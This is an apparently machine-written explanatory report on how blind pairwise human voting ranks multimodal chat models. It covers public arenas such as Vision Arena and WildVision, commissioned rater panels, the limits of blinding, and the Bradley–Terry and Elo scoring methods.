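# Blind Human Preference Evaluation of Multimodal Chat Models: Pairwise Votes, Leaderboards and Their Biases

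## What is being measured and how it came about

Blind human preference evaluation is a method of ranking AI chat models. People read two answers to the same question without knowing which models wrote them, and say which they prefer. A statistical procedure turns thousands of these choices into a score for each model, and the scores determine the ranking. The method became well known through rankings of text-only models. Large public rankings of models that also accept images date from 2024.

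A multimodal chat model is an assistant that responds in text to a user's images, and sometimes audio or video. *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an exchange in which a user uploaded a photograph of a car's dashboard with the single word "yo". Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus described the picture in a paragraph and gave the car's speed as 16 or 17 km/h. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed nine items, starting with the check-engine light and the handbrake warning, and gave the speed as zero. The user then asked how fast the engine was turning. Opus answered 1650 to 1700 revolutions per minute, and GPT-4o answered 1658, the same digits as the time on the dashboard clock, 16:58. When the user objected that the needle stood at 1000, both models switched to 1000. When the user asked whether they were sure, both changed their answers again, Opus to about 1500 and GPT-4o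 to saying that the engine was off.

Some of this is easy to mark, since an answer that misreads the needle is wrong. But nobody can write down in advance the correct reply to "yo", or make a rule for whether an owner with a dirty dashboard and two warning lights would be helped more by a paragraph or a list.

### Why not a test with fixed answers

Most tests of multimodal models have fixed answers. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard ones as static sets of questions, usually a single turn long, each with a multiple-choice key or an exact string to match. This format works for reading an odometer but not for requests with no single right answer. When another user in the launch post asked for a joke about planes, one model replied with a run of puns and another declined, saying that such jokes might be insensitive. When a user asked two models to rate a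 logo for a relaxation business, GPT-4 Turbo gave it 8 out of 10 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it 3. Fixed questions can also leak into models' training data. Questions that users make up on the spot are harder to train for in this way.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *WildVision* that gains on fixed tests do not always show up in users' daily experience. Their results allow a rough check, because they list each model's rating from human votes beside its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. The two measures agree at the extremes. GPT-4o had the highest score and the highest rating, and InstructBLIP had the lowest score and the second-lowest rating. The measures disagree on some models in between. The small model Bunny scored 38.2 on MMMU and CogVLM scored 32.1, but CogVLM's rating was 95 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 63% of their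 matchups. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than OpenAI's older GPT-4V on MMMU, but its rating was 32 points lower.

So the votes carry information that the test does not, but the comparison cannot show whether that information is better. CogVLM may have been more useful on ordinary photographs, which MMMU hardly covers, or it may have been better at writing answers that people like.

### Why two answers instead of a mark out of ten

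An evaluator can ask people to score each answer out of ten, but the score depends on the rater as well as the answer. One person gives an eight to anything without an obvious error, while another reserves it for exceptional answers. If a fixed group of raters each score hundreds of answers, a statistician can estimate how strict each rater is and correct for it. On an open website, a visitor may judge one or two answers and never return, which leaves little data for that estimate. Standards also change over time. Someone who gave an image description a nine in 2024 might well give it a six today because they have since seen better ones.

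Comparing two answers avoids most of the problems of rating each one on a scale. A strict judge and a lenient one can agree that the left answer is better, and neither has to keep their scores consistent from month to month. If two answers give different engine speeds for the same photograph, the disagreement also prompts the judge to check the photograph, which a single confident answer might not do.

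A choice between two answers doesn't show how good either one is. A model can win because its answer was excellent or because the other was dreadful, so a ranking built from these choices doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough to rely on. Evaluators recover a little of this information by letting people reject both answers. Of the 8,076 votes Lu and colleagues counted in WildVision, people picked a winner in 5,771, called a tie in 979 and marked both answers as bad in 1,326, or about one in six.

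### The terms

A *battle* is one blind comparison of two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. The judge ends it with a *vote* that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad. The conversation may run for several turns before the vote, as in the dashboard example.

Battles take place in two settings. A *public arena* is an open website where volunteers bring their own prompts and vote on the answers. A *commissioned panel* is a group of paid raters who compare answers to prompts chosen by the evaluation's organiser. A public arena collects a great many questions that people actually wanted to ask, but its operators know almost nothing about those people. The organiser of a panel knows who the raters are and can give every model the same questions, but has to guess what users would have asked.

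A *leaderboard* is a published table that ranks models by *score*, an estimate of each model's strength in points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the higher-scoring model wins a battle. Scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength and calculates the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths.

### Answering about images and making them

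Ranking assistants that answer questions about images is a different task from ranking systems that generate images, though the same company does both and the names are easy to confuse. To rank assistants, a judge compares two text answers about a picture the user supplies, while to rank image generators, a judge compares two pictures made from the user's description. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a second place in August 2026 on a text-to-image leaderboard, which does not measure how well any Microsoft model can interpret an image such as a dashboard.

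Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the company that runs the largest of these sites. In a post accompanying the release of its past leaderboards, it listed ten arenas, five of which rank systems that make or edit images and video. Vision Arena, the leaderboard for battles that include an image, is the relevant one for this report. Uploaded PDF files have had their own leaderboard, Document Arena, since March 2026. None of the ten ranks assistants on questions about audio or video clips, so nearly all the evidence from public voting on multimodal chat concerns still images.

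Users sometimes request images in Vision Arena battles where the models cannot produce them, so their votes compare two replies that both lack the requested picture. In late August 2025, Google's image generator nano-banana attracted many people who wanted pictures, and some of their requests ended up in these battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company responded on 2 September 2025 by adding an automatic filter that uses a language model to find such prompts and excludes them from the vision scores.

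### From WildVision to Vision Arena

Chatbot Arena, whose text leaderboard dates back to May 2023, is an open site where users compare two anonymous models side by side and then vote. WildVision applied this format to images. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and three universities built the site and gathered 8,076 votes over 102 days. Their leaderboard of 29 May 2024 ranked 22 models, with GPT-4o first based on 434 battles. Reka, a developer of multimodal models, used a commissioned panel instead of open voting in 2024 to compare its models with its competitors'.

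Chatbot Arena added image support in June 2024. Between 10 and 25 June it collected 17,429 votes on battles containing an image, or more than a thousand a day, compared with an average of about eighty for WildVision. The first leaderboard listed nine models, from GPT-4o at 1226 points down to Claude 3 Haiku at 1000. Chou and colleagues remarked in the launch post that the order closely resembled the one for text, with exceptions. For example, Claude 3 Opus stood well above Gemini 1.5 Flash on text but level with it on images. Such exceptions are the reason for keeping a separate leaderboard for images.

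The image leaderboard had passed 100,000 votes by 23 October 2024, according to the paper in which Chou and colleagues introduced VisionArena. VisionArena, written as one word, is a dataset of 230,000 conversations from the site, 30,000 of which are battles with votes. LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) listed 532,681 votes and 79 models on 6 October 2025. Arena's page (2026) listed 694,202 votes and 102 models on 13 March 2026.

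That is the newest dated total, and the true figure is certainly higher now. Arena was still adding models to the vision leaderboard on 19 October 2026. Since 12 May 2026, its scores have also included votes from battles that the site creates by converting a tenth of single-model chat sessions.

Vision Arena gained about 161,500 votes in the 158 days between the October and March counts, or roughly a thousand a day, about the same rate as in its first two weeks. (The figure is approximate because Arena sometimes changes its filters and discards old votes.) By then the leaderboard had grown from nine models to 102. Many of the older models no longer need new votes, but new models arrive every few weeks and have to share a daily number of votes that had hardly grown, at least until the spring of 2026.

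### From a higher rank to a better assistant

On the leaderboard of 13 March 2026, a Google model ranked first with 1288 points and an OpenAI model third with 1278. These scores summarize votes. A reader who concludes from them that the Google model is the better assistant for photographs, charts or scanned letters is relying on a series of assumptions, most of which companies leave unstated when they announce their rank.

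1. Judges compare blind. The voter does not know which model wrote which answer, and cannot work it out from the answers themselves.
2. One scale fits the votes. A single strength for each model accounts for who beats whom. If one model wins on documents and loses on jokes, its score is an average that may describe neither.
3. There are enough votes. Another few thousand votes from the same people would leave the two models in the same order.
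4. Voters recognise correct answers. The owner of the car can look at the needle again. A student who uploads a homework problem may have no idea which of two solutions is right.
5. Style does not decide. An answer does not win because it is longer, has more headings or sounds friendlier.
6. The prompts and voters are representative. The people who vote, and the images they upload, resemble the people and the images for which the reader wants an assistant.
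7. Published scores are not selected. Developers do not test many versions in private and publish only the one that did best. Arena has a commercial interest here as well, since its paid evaluations reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported.
8. Models are sampled fairly. Each model appears often enough, and against a suitable range of opponents. In March 2026 the number of votes per model on Vision Arena ran from 809 to 81,858.

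Therefore the higher-ranked model is the better assistant.

The premises fail in different ways. Too few votes make the order of closely rated models unreliable, but a 200-point gap would still hold. Voters who cannot tell a correct reading of a chart from a plausible one could rank the wrong model first by any margin, and more such votes would only make the error look more certain.

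## How a blind comparison is set up

The first assumption on that list, that judges compare blind, depends on how the two answers are presented to them. Public arenas and commissioned panels present them differently. Most of the detail on both comes from full accounts that researchers published in 2024.

### A battle in the public arena

In the summer of 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena could ask a question about an image, such as a photograph of a train timetable, without registering. They only had to accept terms that let the operators store and publish the conversation. According to Chou and colleagues, a router checked whether the first message contained an image, then randomly picked two vision models if it did or two models from the text pool if it didn't. The site allowed only one image per conversation, so votes from this period can't be used to judge which models are good at comparing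 two photographs.

WildVision's site accepted only conversations about images. Chou and colleagues put text-only chats and image chats on one page, hoping that people who came for text would try images too.

The site screened the image for sexual content and child abuse material before either answer appeared. It ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent content, and in battles it also ran the user's text through OpenAI's moderation tool. The votes therefore provide no evidence about how models handle such requests. They also exclude harmless images that the filters flagged by mistake, which might include some medical photographs.

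The two answers appeared side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". Battles in the released data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single pair of answers. The site showed the models' names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Arena's *How It Works* describes the same sequence today. Roboflow (2025), a computer-vision software company, has since opened an image arena with the same design.

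Visitors without a picture could press a button for a random one from five public research datasets, which contained New Yorker cartoons, charts, scanned documents, photographs with text in them, and paintings. They still had to think of a question. Conversations about these preset images made up around 15% of the single-model and other chats that Chou and colleagues released. The researchers left such images out of the battle data because they wanted the rankings to reflect what users bring themselves. Including the presets would have made every score depend partly on the operators' choice of datasets. Developers may also have trained their models on those datasets.

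WildVision's interface worked in much the same way. Lu and colleagues also let voters write down a reason for their choice. Both models ran with the same settings, which voters could change, for example to allow longer answers. In 1,440 of WildVision's votes, about 18%, the models were not anonymous. Chou and colleagues calculated their scores from anonymous battles only.

### A commissioned panel

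*Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes Reka's comparison of ten multimodal chat models, three of them its own. In each task, a rater from an outside data company saw one prompt and up to four answers, with guidelines on how to judge them. Because one task could not cover all ten models, each prompt appeared in several tasks, each with a different random subset of the models, and all combinations were equally likely.

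A panel with four answers per question yields six pairwise comparisons from one reading of the question, while an arena battle yields one. The six are not independent, because a rater who misreads the image may get all of them wrong.

Raters also indicated how strong their preferences were, and Reka discarded the weakest grade before calculating scores. This is reasonable, since someone who barely sees a difference is close to guessing, but it changes what the score measures. Suppose model A's answer is slightly better on 90 prompts out of 100 and model B's is clearly better on the other ten. A would win 90% of the battles in a public arena, where a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Reka's rule could remove those 90 votes, and B would then win every remaining comparison.

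*Vibe-Eval* (Padlewski, Bain and colleagues, 2024), another Reka evaluation, used a similar scheme with 13 models and 269 prompts, but raters also saw a reference answer written by a member of the Reka team. One prompt shows a pair of scissors lying on a tape measure and asks how long they are. Reka Core answered 20 centimetres, which looks plausible at a glance. According to the reference answer, the scissors start near the 113 mark and end around 130, so they are about 17 centimetres long. A rater who sees this answer doesn't have to notice for themselves that the scissors don't start at zero.

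Raters who are given a reference answer can rely on it too heavily. Padlewski and colleagues saw this on difficult prompts, where raters often lacked the knowledge to decide how much credit a partly correct answer deserved. Ordinary users have no reference answer, so giving one to raters makes the test less a measure of what users would prefer and more a measure of how well responses match a written solution.

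Padlewski and colleagues also stopped asking raters to rank the answers. Raters instead answered questions about each one separately, such as how accurate it was, and the researchers inferred preferences from the replies. They had found that people who have to rank answers tend to choose arbitrarily when they have no real reason to prefer either one.

The panel produced about 20,000 pairwise preferences, including ties. After the researchers counted the weakest preferences as ties, ties made up 71% of comparisons on the normal prompts and 77% on the hard ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, roughly 5,000 comparisons had a winner, or between 60 and 70 for each of the 78 possible pairs of models. Human annotators agreed on about 99% of the comparisons that neither side had called a tie. This figure is so high partly because it excludes the close calls.

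### What "blind" covers

A comparison is blind if, when voting, the judge cannot tell better than chance which model wrote which answer. This keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. For example, a judge who pays for one company's assistant or dislikes another company's chief executive should not be able to favor or penalize either company's model. Evaluations usually hide the models' names, but this does not guarantee that the comparison is blind.

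Evaluators often combine blinding with other safeguards, and readers can easily take the word "blind" to promise all of them.

Pairing models at random stops an organiser from giving a favoured model weak opponents. It doesn't require blinding, since a site can draw two models at random and still show their names. Random pairing also need not make every pair equally likely. Under Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and these models are typically equally likely to be selected, with adjustments.

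Random placement guards against voters' habit of choosing the answer on the left or the one that comes first. If one model always appeared on the left, this habit would raise its score even though no voter knew its name. The habit seems weak among people judging image chat. WildVision's voters chose the left answer 2,932 times and the right answer 2,839 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

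Blinding does not make an evaluation independent of the model's developer. Reka's raters did not know whose answers they were reading, but Reka assembled the prompts, built the annotation software, set the rule for discarding votes and published the result. A company in that position can favour its own model without intending to, for instance by testing the skills it has worked on hardest.

An organiser could check the blinding by asking judges, after they vote but before the names appear, to guess which model wrote each answer. If the judges guessed correctly more often than chance, the blinding would have failed to that extent. Neither Chou and colleagues nor Ormazabal and colleagues report such a check.

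### Names, manner and speed

The simplest way for blinding to fail is for a model to give its name. Visitors to a public arena can ask for it, and some models will answer. Under Chatbot Arena's 2024 rules, votes would not count if a model's identity came out during the conversation. Raters in a panel cannot ask, because the organiser chooses the questions. The organiser can also search the answers for names before raters see them, although Ormazabal and colleagues do not mention doing so.

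A recognisable writing style is harder to deal with. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper about the text arena, describes a method that identifies the model behind an anonymous reply with more than 95% accuracy. The paper is about vote rigging, and an ordinary visitor would not do nearly as well as a method built to identify models. But the result shows that plenty of identifying information remains in the text after the name is removed.

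Differences in answer length remain visible when model names are hidden. Chou and colleagues gave models the same 500 image prompts and counted the tokens, or word fragments, in their answers. The open model InternVL2 26B averaged 515 tokens per answer, and Claude 3 Haiku averaged 155. A person who had read a few dozen answers from each could probably tell them apart by length.

Most voters in a public arena get little practice at recognising models on the site itself. The battles in the VisionArena dataset came from 14,031 users, about two battles each, and involved 17 models. Some of those users will have known one model's style from daily use elsewhere. Panels usually have fewer judges, who see the same models repeatedly. In *WorldJen* (2026), an evaluation of video generation systems, seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on six models, an average of 385 votes per annotator. The organisers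 did not tell them how many models there were, but an attentive annotator may well have worked out the number after a few hundred clips.

Public arenas and panels both leave a model's style in its answers, so voters may recognise the model. An organiser could have every answer rewritten in a uniform style, but then the judges would no longer be comparing what users receive. Recognition does harm mainly when voters want the model to win or lose. A voter who thinks "this is probably Claude" but has no feelings about Claude will vote as before.

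The third leak is speed. In a live battle, both models write while the visitor waits, and a small model may finish long before a large one. The difference gives a clue to each model's identity. It can also affect the vote directly if the visitor gets impatient with the slower answer or has already accepted the faster one. Chou and colleagues don't describe any way of hiding this difference. A panel avoids the problem if the organiser collects the answers before the raters read them.

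On live pages, *WorldJen* keeps the vote buttons locked until both videos have loaded and begun to play at the same moment. An image-chat arena could likewise hide differences in speed by holding back both answers until the slower one was complete, but it is less clear whether it should. People who use an assistant every day care how long it takes, and a test that hides speed leaves this out. But the delay in a battle depends partly on how busy the provider's servers are, which has little to do with the model.

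### Speech and video

Spoken answers give evaluators another way to recognise a model, since a commercial assistant's voice may be as familiar as its name. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran blind comparisons of ten speech models. Evaluators read the instructions and the ability being tested, such as recognising emotion in a voice or understanding background noise. They then listened to the user's recording and two unnamed spoken replies, chose the reply that showed that ability better, and wrote a short reason. This comparison is narrower than one in a public arena, which helps to identify a model's weaknesses, but evaluators who follow the instructions will ignore other things that a user would care about.

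The researchers paired models with similar scores rather than at random, because comparing close rivals gives more information about their ranking than comparing models when the winner is predictable. They gathered 1,912 comparisons from 213 annotators and kept 1,602 after quality checks. The annotators chose the reply shown at the top 49% of the time and the one at the bottom 51%, so position again made little difference.

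Du and colleagues also entered replies recorded by people as an eleventh contestant, which came fifth overall. This result is hard to interpret because listeners may have recognised that a reply came from a person and judged it by different standards. Outside programs could not connect to some of the models, so the researchers captured those models' replies through a microphone. They standardised the procedure, but these recordings may still have sounded different from the rest, which could have given listeners a clue to which models produced them.

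An evaluation can keep voices from identifying the models by making every model use the same ones. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis does this on its leaderboard for systems that read scripts aloud. Every system imitates the same eight speakers, so listeners compare delivery and sound quality instead of choosing the voice they like. Voice assistants are harder to standardise, because some produce speech directly and others produce only text. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), the researchers ran live voice conversations through a common framework, with the same instructions for all models and the same speech components for those without audio of their own. Models with native speech kept their own sound, so a listener could still tell some of them apart.

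For questions about video, the designs resemble Reka's panel. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) collected answers from 19 models to 497 questions about 489 online videos. People compared the answers in pairs, producing about 94,000 annotations, enough for each of the 171 possible pairs of models to be compared about once on every question. A public arena could not cover the pairs so evenly, because its visitors all ask different things. The dataset is meant to test automatic judges, not to rank the 19 models for users.

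*EgoVoice* (2026) describes an assistant that watches through a wearer's camera and decides when to speak. Each evaluator watched the same first-person clip twice, with a different assistant's voice laid over it each time, and picked one or called a tie. The developers recruited 100 paid workers per comparison and dropped those who failed an attention check, which left between 252 and 267 judgments for each comparison. Both versions of their own system beat a rival, MiniCPM-o 4.5, by about 45% to 32%, with the rest ties. A test like this cannot hide when each assistant speaks, and timing is part of the quality of an answer, since warning a cook after the pan has caught fire is a bad answer however it is worded.

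### Second in one test, 13th in another

Two evaluations from 2024 show how much a model's ranking can depend on the evaluation's design. Reka's panel placed Reka Core second of ten models with a score of 1130, ahead of Claude 3 Opus with 1073. On the usual scale, that gap means Core won about 58% of the counted comparisons between them. In the VisionArena data, collected from public votes between February and September 2024, Opus ranked 8th of 17 and Core ranked 13th.

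The ranks exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because VisionArena included models released after Reka's test, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which pushed the older ones down. Comparing only the models that appeared in both evaluations is fairer. The table also gives their scores from Vibe-Eval's human raters.

| Model | Score, Ormazabal and colleagues | Score on normal prompts, Padlewski and colleagues | Score on hard prompts, Padlewski and colleagues | Rank of 17, Chou and colleagues |
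|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 Turbo in VisionArena) | 1201 | 1277 | 1224 | 5 |
| Reka Core | 1130 | 1168 | 1009 | 13 |
| Reka Flash | 1082 | 1163 | 1080 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1073 | 1117 | 1134 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1069 | 1060 | 1051 | 10 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 1022 | 974 | 1025 | 14 |

Of the six models, OpenAI's came first and LLaVA last in both Reka's panel and VisionArena. Of the other four, Reka's panel ranked both Reka models above both Anthropic models, while VisionArena's voters did the reverse.

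The large share of description prompts in Reka's set can't explain the reversal by itself, unless those prompts were quite different from the captioning requests in Chou and colleagues' data. Requests for a basic or advanced description of an image made up 43.5% of Reka's set, which would help a model that was especially good at describing images. But when Chou and colleagues ranked the models on captioning requests alone, Core came 14th, four places below Claude 3 Sonnet.

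The choice of prompts within a category may still matter a great deal. Vibe-Eval comes close to an experiment on this, because the models and the rating method stayed the same while the prompts changed. Core led Opus by 51 points on the normal prompts and trailed it by 125 on the hard ones. The Reka team expected Core to do badly on the hard set because they had built it from questions that Core got wrong. This selection hurt the company's own model, but a set built from another model's failures could just as easily have favored it.

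The judges also differed. Reka's raters were paid, followed guidelines and judged answers to questions other people had written. VisionArena's voters judged answers to their own questions and could continue the conversation before voting. Chou and colleagues found that the Claude 3 models scored better in conversations with several turns, which may have helped Opus a little. Reka also discarded weak preferences, while VisionArena counted every vote. If Opus tended to win narrowly and Core by a wide margin, that difference alone could have changed their order.

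The model versions probably differed. Core had not finished training when Reka published its results, and VisionArena used a version dated 1 May 2024. A later version would normally be better, which would make the reversal harder to explain, but a late change may have made Core less pleasant to chat with.

Reka ran the test itself. It chose the prompts, and it used the same annotation software to collect training data through outside companies, so Core may have learned to please the sort of rater who later judged it. Favouritism is a less convincing explanation, since Reka's own text-only panel put Opus 94 points ahead of Core. WildVision, a public arena run by academic researchers, did not list Core, but it rated Reka Flash at 1107 and Opus at 1100, the same order as in Reka's multimodal panel. With 513 battles for Flash and 908 for Opus, the seven-point gap is effectively a tie, but that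 is still a better result for Reka than Flash got in VisionArena.

The published data cannot separate these explanations, because the prompts, the raters, the versions, the treatment of weak preferences and the organiser all changed together. A study would have to change one at a time, for example by giving a sample of VisionArena battles to paid raters and scoring their judgments with and without the weakest preferences. Chou and colleagues did part of this by asking experts to judge a sample of battles again, but that tests only the choice of judge.

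## How votes become scores and ranks

Raw win rates can put models in the wrong order because they ignore the strength of the opponents. Suppose two new models had joined the image leaderboard in June 2024, when it ran from GPT-4o at 1226 points down to Claude 3 Haiku at 1000. Model X won 70 of 100 battles against Haiku, and Model Y won 50 of 100 against GPT-4o. X has the higher win rate, but Y should rank higher because it matched the best model on the board, while X only beat the worst.

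Real opponents are more mixed than this, but the problem remains. An older model won many of its battles against models that have since left the site, while a newcomer faces only current models. The pairing rules can worsen the problem. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which covers the statistics of the text leaderboard, reports that the site deliberately paired models of similar strength. If every model mostly faces models as strong as itself, every win rate moves towards 50%, and the best model's record looks much like an average model's.

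### Elo ratings

Chatbot Arena first dealt with this by borrowing the Elo system from chess. Every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected result. After each game the system adjusts both ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets the size of the step. A strong favourite gains little by winning because its expected result was already close to 1, while an outsider gains a lot.

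The final ratings depend on the order of the battles. If models A and B both start at 1000, with K at 32, and A wins the first battle, A then has 1016 points and B has 984. A is now a slight favourite in the second battle, with an expected result of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points if B wins. A would then finish on 998.5 and B on 1001.5, although each has one win. If B had won the first battle and A the second, A would have finished ahead.

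This makes sense in chess, where players improve and last month's games reflect their strength better than games from ten years ago, but a released chat model normally stays the same. To cope with unstable ratings, the operators first shuffled the battles into 1,000 different orders and ran the calculation on each, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that started the site. According to *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Elo scores for language models become stable after 100 or more such orders. In December 2023 the operators dropped the step-by-step method. Chess federations need it because results reach them one at a time from all over the world, but LMSYS had a record of every battle and could use all of them at once.

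### The Bradley–Terry model

The replacement was the Bradley–Terry model. If A has strength a and B has strength b, both positive numbers, then:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

In the Bradley–Terry model, a competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 2 in 60% of battles. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

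Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so a computer searches for the set of strengths that would have made the actual votes most probable. Statisticians call that probability the likelihood. For a single pair in which A won 60 battles of 100, it is proportional to p^60 × (1 − p)^40, where p is A's chance of winning, and it peaks at p = 0.6. For a whole leaderboard the computer would have to multiply together the probabilities of several hundred thousand votes, and the product would be too small for it to store. As Clayton, in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, explains, programmers add up logarithms instead, which leads to the same strengths:

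log-likelihood = the sum, over all votes, of log P(winner beats loser)

At the maximum, the formula predicts as many wins for each model, against the opponents it actually met, as the model really had. This corrects for the quality of opponents. X's strength must yield 70 wins in 100 against Haiku, and Y's must yield 50 in 100 against GPT-4o. The order of the votes has no effect, since a sum is the same in any order.

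Chou and colleagues fitted the same formula to image battles using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur. Each battle becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for the others. The fitted coefficients are the logarithms of the models' strengths.

The votes determine only the ratios between strengths, so doubling every strength would leave all the predictions unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, only the differences between scores matter, and the operators have to choose a fixed value for one score as an anchor. According to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Chatbot Arena fixed the open model Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores on the same scale. The top score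 on the image board was 1,226 in June 2024 and 1,288 in March 2026, but the 62-point difference measures progress only if the anchor and the statistical adjustments stayed the same throughout.

Arena still uses this model. LMArena says its open-source package, *Arena-Rank*, powers all of its leaderboards. The package fits the basic Bradley–Terry model and an extended version with extra terms, which the company uses for style control. Since May 2026, extra terms have also corrected for two biases in the battles that the site creates from single-model chats. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The regression estimates both advantages together with the models' strengths, which keeps the advantages out of the scores as long as each is about the same size for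 every model.

Scale AI's *Methodology* describes leaderboards that follow Chatbot Arena's calculation but use comparisons made by the company's own evaluators.

### What a point is worth

Leaderboards convert strengths to a scale that chess players will recognise. If model A is d points ahead of model B, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the opening example, X's 70 wins in 100 give it a score of 1147, which is 147 points above Haiku's. Y and GPT-4o both score 1226, so the formula predicts that Y would beat X about 61% of the time.

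Some papers describe the conversion in a way that, read literally, would change the meaning of every gap. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, defines the probabilities with the natural exponential (powers of e, about 2.718), then describes multiplying the coefficients by 400. Huang and colleagues describe the step in the same way. A 400-point gap would then mean odds of 2.7 to one instead of ten to one. Converting natural-log coefficients to the chess scale requires multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7.

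| Gap in points | Chance that the higher model wins, powers of ten | The same gap, powers of e |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| 71 | 60.1% | 54.4% |
| 226 (GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, June 2024) | 78.6% | 63.8% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 73.1% |

Chatbot Arena's 2023 switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry ratings shows which column applied to it. LMSYS reported that the two sets of ratings were very similar on average, and Elo uses powers of ten. If LMSYS had multiplied natural-log coefficients by 400, every gap between ratings would have become 2.3 times as wide. Multiplying by 400 is correct if the software already measures the coefficients in powers of ten, which it probably does, though the papers don't say so.

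Other sites do use the second column. The published code of BigCodeArena, an arena for coding models, has a base-ten setting in its Bradley–Terry function but never uses it, and multiplies natural-log coefficients by 400. A 71-point lead there means winning 54% of battles, equivalent to a lead of about 31 points on the usual scale. Comparing point gaps across leaderboards therefore requires first checking which scale each one uses.

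### Ties and "both bad"

The formula doesn't allow for ties, because the two models' chances of winning add up to 100%. LMSYS therefore counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Huang and colleagues describe the same rule in whole numbers, with a tie counting as one win and one loss and a decisive vote as two wins, so that every vote has the same total weight. Clayton explains that the doubling began as a workaround for standard regression software, which accepted only wins and losses. The programmers copied every row of the data and gave the two copies of each tie opposite results.

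Suppose that A beats B in 60 battles, loses 20 and ties 20. Splitting the ties gives 70 wins to 30, a gap of 147 points. Dropping them, an option that Huang and colleagues mention, gives a gap of 191 points. Splitting counts indifference as evidence that the models are close, while dropping leaves only the battles in which people had a preference. Both rules are defensible, but a reader has to know which one a leaderboard uses before turning points into percentages.

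Counting "both bad" votes as ties is harder to defend. Clayton's code starts by giving every vote the value of a tie and then changes the votes that have a winner, so "both bad" remains a tie. BigCodeArena's code explicitly groups the two kinds of vote. As a result, a "both bad" vote for two models that misread a medicine label affects the scores exactly as a tie vote does for two models that read it perfectly. Only "both bad" votes, about one in six on WildVision, indicate whether an answer was good enough, and the fit uses them only to pull two scores together. An operator could easily publish each model's share of "both bad" votes beside its score.

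The battles that Arena creates from ordinary chats contain no ties. Users can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips. If the 20 people in the example who would have called a tie skip instead, the gap grows from 147 points to 191, even though opinions are the same. If they choose a side at random, the gap stays at about 147. Arena's two corrections for these battles adjust for position and company, but not for the missing ties.

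Statisticians have had better ways to handle ties since the 1960s. Fang and colleagues list two models, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, that can also predict how often two competitors will tie.

### Which models meet

An operator can pair models at random or favor the pairs whose next vote would be most informative, which is called active sampling. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues describe, the site estimated how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about each pair's win rate, and drew pairs in proportion to that reduction. The uncertainty is proportional to 1/√n after n votes, so the reduction from one more vote is proportional to 1/√n − 1/√(n+1). If two pairs are otherwise alike, one with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to be drawn as one with 100.

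Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes on text models. Random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision, while active sampling needed 4,400. For the scores, random pairing needed 17,200 votes and active sampling 16,400. The reduction is much smaller for scores, probably because the Bradley–Terry fit already uses two models' results against common opponents to compare them.

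Active sampling leaves some pairs with many more votes than others. This matters only when the formula doesn't describe every pair exactly, because the pairs that meet most often then have the most influence on the scores. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided each vote's weight by the probability that the site would draw that pair. In July 2025 Arena announced an improved version of this weighting. It warned that confidence intervals would widen, because a few votes on a rare pair now have a large effect, and that more ranks would be tied on boards with few votes per model, such as the vision board.

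The weighting can restore the balance between common and rare pairs, but it can't supply results for two models that were never compared. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* therefore overstates what the weighting does when it says that it makes scores unbiased however the site sets its sampling probabilities.

Rankings can be less accurate when some models have fought more battles than others. Michigan Engineering (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave several rating systems part of two crowdsourced datasets and checked how well the resulting rankings matched win rates in the rest. Glicko, a chess rating system like Elo, gave the most consistent results, especially when the numbers of battles were unequal. The Bradley–Terry system that Chatbot Arena introduced in December 2023 could be as accurate, but only when the numbers were equal. The test did not cover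 the weighting of July 2025, which should help.

### Conditions for a fair fit

The weighting addresses one of several assumptions behind the scores. Another is that both the model and the crowd voting on it stay the same while votes are being collected.

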